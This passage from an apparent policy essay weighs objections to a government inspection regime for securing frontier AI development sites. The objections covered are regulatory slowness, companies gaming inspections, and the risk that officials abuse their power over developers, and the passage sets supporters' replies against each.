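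Regulation is also slow. Mark and Scher, who favor government approval of AI models, concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too burdensome for such a fast-moving field. The chemical program's old cybersecurity guidance is an example of the problem. Supporters answer that walls and guard procedures change much more slowly than models do, and that a rule specifying results can stay the same while the technology used to meet it improves. Such a rule works well for limiting how fast data can leave a site, but less well for new kinds of attack, which the agency may not understand until after the first theft.

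Critics also expect companies to concentrate on passing inspections. GAO's 2015 findings show that even an approved plan may not describe what happens at the site. Supporters would have inspectors test the defenses directly, such as by trying to carry a drive past the guards. That is a good answer if the agency has people who can do it, but CISA would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

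The objection about power is harder to answer. Khan compares audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups that reach the frontier, and warns that the largest developers may shape the standards because they have most of the expertise. Officials could also misuse their power to stop work at a handful of sites, for example by threatening a developer that had criticized the President. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern.

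Supporters can point out that officials already pressure developers through export controls and contracts, often without published criteria. A statute could replace some of that pressure with a written standard, reasons for each decision and quick access to a judge, but only if Congress also limited the informal methods. Otherwise a developer could pass every inspection and still lose an export license without explanation.
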